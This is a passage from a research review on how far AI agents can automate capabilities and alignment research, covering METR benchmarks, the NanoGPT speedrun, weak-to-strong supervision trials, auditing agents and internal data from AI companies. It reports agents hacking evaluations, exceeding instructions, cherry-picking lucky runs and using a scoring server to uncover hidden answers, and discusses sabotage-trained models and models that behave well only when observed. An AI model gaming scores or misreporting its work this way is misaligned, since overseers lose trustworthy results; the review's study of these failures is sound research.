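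Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, which Kwa and colleagues partly acknowledged. A program scores every task, so there is little room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involves other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. AI research often has all the features these tasks mostly lack. A team planning a large training run has to share computing power with colleagues, and one overlooked fault can waste weeks.

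In his clarifications for METR, Thomas Kwa acknowledges that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. Its suite therefore leaves out work that looks hopeless for AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

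The SWE-Lancer result makes it harder to use task length to predict the order of automation. It suggests that length predicts success well across METR's range of seconds to many hours, but might predict little among the jobs an employer would consider handing over to AI.

### Work that a computer can check

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The original program makes the work easy to check, because a correct copy gives the same output for the same input. If the outputs differ, the copy is wrong and the agent can keep working. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

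METR found the same pattern in a wider study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. When progress was easy to verify, agents finished projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as recreating software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, at stealth and at predicting what an adversary would do. Safety research needs some of these skills. For example, AI control researchers have to anticipate how a misaligned model would try to evade their safeguards.

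Automatic checks can still be wrong. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive steps or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated, so people review METR's results after a program has scored them.

Proof assistants such as Lean provide a much stricter check. They accept a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In autumn 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

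Someone reading one line a second without stopping would need 201 days for the first version and 21 hours for the second. A computer can check either, so mathematicians don't need to read the whole proof to trust it. But they must still confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is far less work. They may also want the shorter version so they can learn from the proof.

That same autumn, the company Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification describes the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects, and its proof fills thousands of pages. People would need many years to formalize it. But once someone has stated the intermediate results precisely, different agents can prove them separately. METR would count much of that work as many shorter tasks, so the project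 doesn't mean that agents now have a time horizon of many years.

Reliable checks therefore let people divide a long project into short pieces, a benefit that the time horizon doesn't capture. An agent can build on another agent's lemma without knowing the proof. In a project to assess whether a model is aligned, one agent's conclusion about what an experiment means may depend on doubtful assumptions, which the next agent has to understand before using the conclusion. The project is then harder to divide, even if it would take people far less time than the classification.

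### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update includes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

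These tests are closer to safety research than most of METR's earlier tasks were. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are one of the five safety areas in Jan Wehner's ranking, and judging philosophical arguments resembles what Joe Carlsmith calls conceptual research. But capabilities researchers also need good evaluations, so the first result is a bad sign for automating both safety and capabilities research.

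Models are improving at evaluation design. METR describes newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its staff would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. But if models went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, their judgement may lag behind their coding by a year or two rather than a decade.

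Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

These comparisons suggest that how easily a result can be checked now predicts agents' success better than task length does. Agents can recreate a program that would take a person weeks to write, but they do worse than people at scoring an argument, which probably takes a person hours at most. However, the tasks differ in many other ways. For example, companies have trained models heavily on code and much less on judging philosophy.

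The two factors are also hard to separate within ordinary software work. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* points out that a one-minute coding task may involve writing one short function, which is easy to define and score. An eight-hour task usually requires some design taste, and a month-long one may involve talking to a client or writing code that others can maintain. If agents fail more often on the month-long task, the cause could be its length or the vaguer standard of success.

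METR's original suite largely avoids this problem because a program scores even the longest tasks. Success still falls as tasks get longer, so length matters even when checking is automatic.

The best evidence on verifiability comes from changing the standard while keeping the work the same. In METR's merge study, mentioned earlier, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. The tasks were no longer than before, but only about half as many successes survived. On the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, success falls from 50% to 25% when a task becomes 6.2 times longer:

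$$3^{1/0.6} \approx 6.2$$

In this rough comparison, having to satisfy a maintainer instead of a test lowers an agent's success rate as much as making the task six times longer. The effect on the 50% horizon could be even larger. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would need a 100% pass rate on the tests to produce acceptable work half the time. No point on METR's curve reaches 100%, so the agent would have no 50% horizon.

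That conclusion is too pessimistic. Maintainers probably reject less of the work on very short tasks, and they reject some human work too. METR also warns only against reading the scores naively, since agents might do better with more careful prompting or a chance to respond to feedback. An agent may need only minutes to fix a maintainer's complaint about style, though a safety researcher's doubt about whether an experiment measures the right thing may not be fixable at all.

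Verifiability doesn't fully explain agents' success rates either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Such code is often fairly easy to test, so other differences between the tasks must matter a great deal.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

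In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The task and hardware are fixed, and contestants can change only how they train the model. Since May 2024, 82 records have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speedup. On average, each record made training about 4% faster.

METR sorted the contributions by whether people or agents had made them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR then compared the cost of an improvement for each group. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If it is right, the whole 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours,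 or nearly three working years. The contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from record 78, which dates from March 2026. It allowed each run up to $10,000 for computing and the model itself. METR calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

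The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original. The maintainer praised one low-level optimization from GPT-5.5.

At METR's estimated rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work, which produces a gain of about 1.3%. If the top horizon belongs to Opus 4.8, that model made most of its 1.5% gain with the first $3,300, and the other $6,700 added very little. A person's work would be expected to produce a gain of about 4% for the full $10,000. Agents found the first few improvements more cheaply than people would, but their gains levelled off sooner.

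The best agent gained only 1.5%, even though a training run takes less than two minutes and produces a clear number, which is about as fast as feedback gets in AI research. This is a problem for the view that verifiability alone determines which tasks are automated first. Ryan Greenblatt found much the same on another heavily optimized problem that was easy to check. In both cases, people had already found the more obvious improvements, so an agent had to come up with new ideas before it could use the feedback to test them.

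The feedback is also noisier than it looks. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up training, but METR checked more carefully and found that the gains were random noise. Suppose identical runs differ by about 1% by chance, and an agent tests 100 useless ideas once each. About 16 of them will look at least 1% better than the known average. Telling a real 1% gain from chance would take about eight runs with the change and eight without it. That is only about half an hour of training in total, but the agent has to know to do it.

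All six models are at least a generation old, and The Decoder notes that newer ones could produce different results. The contest may also understate how much agents can help inside AI companies. By METR's estimate, people have spent thousands of hours on one short training program, whereas a company's newest code probably has many inefficiencies that nobody has had time to fix.

### Faster fine-tuning with newer models

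METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) is a pilot study of a related kind of capabilities research, in which people work with an AI model. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to try to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small amount of data. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

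Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made participants about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this better evidence than researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, since nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken with the other model.

The result is close to what METR's simulation of future work would predict. In that simulation, speed grew with the time horizon to the power of 0.39, so a 1.8-fold speedup would require a horizon about 4.5 times as long. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that would be 54 hours, only slightly more than the working-week horizon that recent models have on METR's newest suite. The agreement may be partly luck, because the simulation relied on three people's guesses and the new study is a small pilot.

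The study also used an unusually favourable task. Participants could time the script after each change, and the clock counted only their active work, not time spent waiting for results.

### From benchmarks to frontier research

Anthropic has used its own AI R&D tasks to judge whether a new model could dangerously speed up AI research. These tests have the same problem as METR's original suite. One of the company's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) described all of them as close to saturation, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. Once most models get nearly full marks, the scores can't be used to distinguish a model that helps with research from one that could do it alone.

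In the same system card, heavy users of the model estimated a median speedup of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few people must have given much higher answers. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that people answer such surveys poorly. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. A benchmark that tests only whether AI can replace a researcher would also miss such an acceleration.

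Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates that AI can complete internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, having raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, and Naam accepts that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for that would leave a gap of about three- to fourfold. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from another index of AI capabilities, which adds uncertainty. Still, a gap of that size is plausible, given how many test-passing changes the maintainers rejected. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening,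 because horizons inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If the gap is widening, even the doubling time, the most robust part of METR's results, would be a poor guide to how fast real research is being automated.

Small experiments also leave out most of what makes frontier training difficult. A three-month training run lasts about 65,000 times as long as a two-minute one and also uses more chips. An agent in the NanoGPT contest can make hundreds of mistakes in a day, but a team preparing a full-scale run might test its final recipe only once. Small models can also be a poor guide to which improvements matter at full scale. Agents could therefore become excellent at small-scale capabilities research while people still decided which results to trust with a company's largest training run.

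## Trials of AI agents on alignment research

Safety researchers have also given agents parts of alignment research to do. Agents have done best on problems where researchers could score the results and run tests within hours. They did badly on an open-ended safety question, but they did no better on an open-ended question about ordinary machine learning.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported an experiment in which Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who may later have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such supervisors would sometimes mark a system's wrong answers as right, and training would reinforce those mistakes.

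Researchers imitate this with a weak model, the teacher, and a strong model, the student. The teacher labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the student learns from those labels. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too. Researchers hope the student can instead use what it has already learned to work out the task the labels were meant to teach.

The measure of success is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. If *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels, then

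$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the student would answer 80% correctly if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 percentage points between them, a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which researchers have in this experiment but would lack for a system that knows more than they do.

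Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, partly because models this small can be fine-tuned in less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate computing environments but could read one another's findings and reuse one another's code. They could submit as many solutions as they liked to a remote server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each solution.

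Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five more days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. They started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, that time would cost $16,800, about as much as the agents did. The result is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on such a problem, but weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people.

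Short training runs were essential. Each agent worked for about 89 hours, enough time for at least 44 consecutive runs but not for a single run lasting a month. Fairly little work had also been done on the problem before. By contrast, agents made little progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, which gave equally clear feedback but had already been heavily optimized.

Most of the methods that the agents found are understandable. One, which had a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It asks the untrained student which reply it prefers and estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It then combines the two opinions. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right about 60% of such examples, while the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. If the teacher is equally likely to err in either direction, the odds that A is better are

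$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.375$$

The probability is about 27%, so the method mostly goes against the teacher's label. If the teacher were right 90% of the time on such examples, the probability would be 69% and the method would mostly keep the teacher's label. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then uses the student's better predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and the cycle repeats.

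People still helped by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR just under three times the researchers' 0.23. In earlier development runs, more detailed guidance in the form of a fixed workflow made agents do worse, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

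### Uneven transfer and gaming

Wen and colleagues tested whether the two best methods from the chat task also worked on two new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer code. They could adjust each method's settings but not the method itself. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double that of the researchers' methods. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

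Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure that trains Anthropic's commercial models. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the unreliable-witness method, which had a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, the method that reached 0.97 has not been tried on the production infrastructure. The trial tested only one method, so a longer search on the larger model might have found a better one.

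The agents also gamed the score. Some exploited patterns in the data that gave away the answers, some kept only the runs that went well by luck, and some used the scoring server to work out answers they were not supposed to see. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to such tricks, but none of them had predicted these. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that its researchers caught and disqualified the gamed entries.

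Because agents could submit without limit, their search would tend to favour methods that happened to suit the test questions, even without cheating. The 0.94 on mathematics suggests that this effect explains little of the best method's success, but the weaker result on code suggests that the method depended partly on features of the original task.

### Evaluation as the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can cheaply try hundreds of ideas, they may not need a good researcher's sense of which will work. People would then spend their time choosing measures that agents can improve on without gaming them.

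This seems right for problems like weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But the remaining work is still hard. Although they knew the correct answer to every question, they failed to foresee how agents would raise the score without solving the problem. For many alignment questions, nobody knows the correct answers, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes could then go unnoticed.

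The experiment provides little evidence about such fuzzy tasks. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single, objective measure of success. People chose weak-to-strong supervision as a stand-in for supervising a superhuman system and decided what a PGR of 0.97 implies about that system, both of which are fuzzy tasks.

Anthropic hopes that progress on the crisp problem will eventually help with the fuzzy ones. A good enough weak-to-strong method could train agents to judge research using only people's imperfect judgements as labels. But nobody can measure the method's PGR on fuzzy problems, so researchers would have to trust that it transfers. The drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code is a reason for caution.

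### Repairing known failures

Other trials have tested whether agents can train a particular bad behaviour out of a model. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built a system that starts with a single example of such behaviour. One agent invents variations of the example to find how far the problem extends. Another repeatedly fine-tunes the model, adjusting the mixture of training data each time, until the model misbehaves less without refusing harmless requests or losing other abilities.

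The failure rate of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 68% to 42% on an existing test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model's scores on two general tests hardly changed. A second model lost other abilities much more easily, so the agent devoted 85% of the training data to preserving them, and sycophancy fell by little more than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had fixed most of the workflow in advance, so this was more a test of automating a known procedure than of automating research.

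*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents more freedom. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each test used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

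Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

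The agents found methods that closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, perhaps because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

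For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

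The researchers also couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. Searching with five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

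Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as starting points made no difference, even when five agents received five different ideas. In April, different starting directions had helped a lot. One possible reason is that the August agents began by surveying published methods, which already included remedies for well-known failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique.

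Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8.

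This result is more encouraging than the production trial in April, but Sonnet 5 was only searching for data that would raise its score on these ten failures. Anthropic's training also has to deal with everything that score doesn't measure. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a failure were too rare or too new to have a benchmark, the agents would have no score to improve.

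Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts in their main experiments. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that a future agent might hide its cheating better.

They also expect progress to slow as failures become harder to observe. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If testing each of 150 methods took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days for a search that now takes two days. This part of alignment research would then face the slowdown that Rohin Shah expected for capabilities research.

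### Auditing models and building evaluations

Researchers test how well an auditor can find failures by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking the auditor to discover it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can score the auditor, which they can't do when auditing a model whose flaws, if any, are unknown.

In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for three agents developed at Anthropic. One held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Another wrote evaluations for behaviours that researchers described to it, and 88% of those evaluations measured what they were supposed to. The third investigated a model with an unknown problem. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, this agent found the root cause 10–13% of the time, or 42% when a further agent combined the findings of several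 investigations.

Combining the results of several investigations is an inexpensive way to use an unreliable agent. If each of four independent investigations had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. A person or program would still have to identify the right answer among the wrong ones, and repetition would not help if every investigation overlooked the same thing.

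The 88% is hard to compare with METR's later finding that none of the evaluations that models designed were useful to its staff. Differences in the task probably explain part of the gap. Anthropic's agent was given a description of the behaviour to test for and had to turn it into a working test. Deciding what is worth measuring, and whether a good score would be reassuring, takes more judgement. If Wen and colleagues are right about the new bottleneck, that judgement matters most.

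Later tools have made the routine part of auditing faster and easier. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses agents to simulate conversations and situations in which a model might misbehave, so a researcher can test a hypothesis about the model in minutes. Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, generates a set of tests for any behaviour a researcher specifies, without needing correct answers.

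Anthropic has also made the auditor's task more realistic. In a January 2026 trial, it asked a person working with an auditing agent to distinguish three models that sabotaged the company's internal work from two harmless ones. Anthropic concluded that such audits can catch an overt saboteur, but these models had not been trained to hide what they did. In March, Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing agents and their tools on the same problems.

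Evidence on the tools is mixed. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to finding one hidden objective in the 2025 study. On AuditBench, the agent did best with tools that only question the model and read its replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that current tools for examining a model's internals give auditing agents no clear advantage. This is a problem for detecting a model that behaves well only while observed, because its replies alone might never reveal the misbehavior.

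### Interpretability experiments

The clearest benchmark of a safety research skill is in interpretability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as text in Portuguese. For each of 20 concepts, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features. It wrote short texts, saw which features responded, revised its texts and then submitted one feature.

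Tan and colleagues compared each choice with one made by human experts. They scored how strongly the feature responded to the concept, how well it distinguished the concept from similar ones, and whether activating it made the model write about the concept. The best of ten agents, which ran on Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 points, while the experts averaged 85.6.

The best agent scored close to the experts at distinguishing concepts, with 92.9 against their 98.9. The agent's feature would respond more strongly to a text about the concept than to one about something else about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts' feature. Agents did much worse than the experts at changing what the model wrote, with a top score of 31.5 against the experts' 57.8. On the underlying scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's features moved the model's text toward the concept by 1.3 points, and the experts' features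 moved it by 2.3.

The agents could measure how features responded to a text, but they couldn't activate a feature and see what the model wrote. They came close to the experts on one skill they could check, but fell far behind on the one they couldn't. This fits Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do much worse when they can't check their own work. Other factors may also have contributed to the gap, since some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for steering models, and agents also misread measurements they did have.

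Other researchers have let agents choose their own interpretability questions. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 form hypotheses about a given topic, test them with a library of 32 methods and check the results. The system completed four case studies, which show that agents can carry out the whole process but not how often they succeed, because another AI agent did the checking.

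Such work is hard to judge even when people have studied the same question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an agent looked competitive when researchers compared its explanations with published ones, but that this scoring method has serious flaws. A model may have read the published explanation during training, in which case it could give the expected answer without having discovered anything.

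### Open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using unpublished research. They gave an agent the central question of a finished paper and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

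One question for the agent, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether the personality a language model displays can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. Researchers care about these personalities because they may affect whether a model cheats or takes actions that nobody approved. The original paper took months of work.

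The agent did all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran many experiments. It also found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly, a result that interested the reviewers. But David Africa, one of the original authors, called the agent's choice of experiments "bizarre", scored the paper 2 out of 6 and rejected it.

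The agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. When it stopped, it had used only about a third of its budget for running the model.

Poor feedback doesn't fully explain this failure. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agent that its drafts were not good enough and identified many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it needed to change the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. They can't be sure, because both papers in their study deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

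The second question was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data has become unreliable. It has no special connection to alignment, and the agent's paper scored even lower, 1 out of 6. Two papers are too few to compare safety research with other research, but they suggest that open-ended questions are hard for agents in both kinds of research. A repeat of one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

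A much larger study from December 2026 supports the same conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 936 agents spent 12 weeks on topics that included interpretability and post-training, and produced 936 studies. In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

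The advantage in rigour may be partly unreal, because when reviewers saw only a paper's text, they missed coding errors that running the code would have exposed.

### What the trials cover

| Trial | Time people need | Feedback delay | How researchers judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training, April 2026 | Two researchers spent 7 days and reached 0.23 | Under 2 hours of training | PGR on test questions with known answers | 0.97 on chat, 0.94 on mathematics, 0.47 on code |
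| Repairing one behaviour (A3), March 2026 | Not measured | One fine-tuning run; time not reported | AI judge and existing benchmarks | Sycophancy fell from 68% to 42% |
| Repairing ten failures, August 2026 | Up to 8 hours to propose an untested idea | About 30 minutes of training, plus scoring | Several benchmarks, one of them hidden | Closed 26–96% of the gap |
| Finding implanted behaviours, July 2025 | Not measured | Probably minutes per conversation | Known hidden behaviours | Found 7 of 10 |
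| Writing evaluations, July 2025 | Not measured | Not reported | Whether a test measured the intended behaviour | 88% did |
| Finding interpretable features, September 2026 | Not measured | Probably seconds to minutes, but none on steering | Comparison with experts' choices | 65.8 points against 85.6 |
| Open-ended question about model personalities, August 2026 | Months | Hours for an experiment; authors' verdict only at the end | Review by the original authors | Rejected, 2 out of 6 |
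| Studies by 936 agents, December 2026 | Not measured | Not reported | Blind comparison with human papers | More rigorous, less novel |

Most of these trials didn't measure how long people would need for the same work, so they can't separate the effect of task length from the effects of feedback and verifiability. The personality question took people longest, but it also had the vaguest standard of success.

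Several kinds of safety work appear to have had no trial. Nobody in these studies asked an agent to write a safety case, decide how far test results apply to a more capable system, or choose a research agenda. There are also no trials in alignment theory or of scalable oversight methods that rely on human judges. These gaps are unsurprising because the tasks are fuzzy or slow to test, but they mean the successful trials come from the part of safety research that was already expected to be easiest to automate.

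AI control is a more surprising gap, because researchers can score a method for catching sabotage by having another model attempt sabotage. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could search for better methods the way they searched for repairs.

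## What data from inside AI companies show

AI companies can see directly which research tasks their staff hand over to agents. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use agents, and METR reported on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. At both companies, AI mostly assists people who still choose the direction of the research. None of the published figures compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research.

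### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had reached this goal. By "intern" it means a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified research work, even when the same work would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. The definition covers fairly long tasks, but only clearly specified ones that a person has chosen. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

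By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents launched. A researcher who kept four agents running for a little over six hours would reach it.

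An agent-workday measures eight hours of an agent's time, regardless of how much work the agent completes. If an agent takes an hour to finish a task that would take a person a day, it adds an eighth of an agent-workday. Eight hours spent on an approach that fails still count as a full agent-workday.

Use also varies greatly between researchers. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. At $150 an hour, a researcher's own day costs $1,200, so the heaviest users' AI use is priced at nearly six times their labour. They probably account for much of the 3.1 average. These sums don't show that the work was worth the money, because OpenAI's own costs are probably lower and researchers may not have to choose between AI and other spending.

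### Which tasks came first

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, by Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January 2026, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote.

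This is roughly the order we would expect if tasks with faster feedback were automated first. A researcher who asks an agent to repair a broken experiment soon finds out whether the repair worked. A training run can last for weeks, but monitoring it consists largely of short checks, so the growth in monitoring is only weak evidence that agents can manage long tasks. Choosing which research direction to fund may take an afternoon, but months can pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right.

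OpenAI has other evidence that agents are replacing technical help from colleagues. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead. This evidence is more convincing than the token counts because it shows researchers asking other people for help less often.

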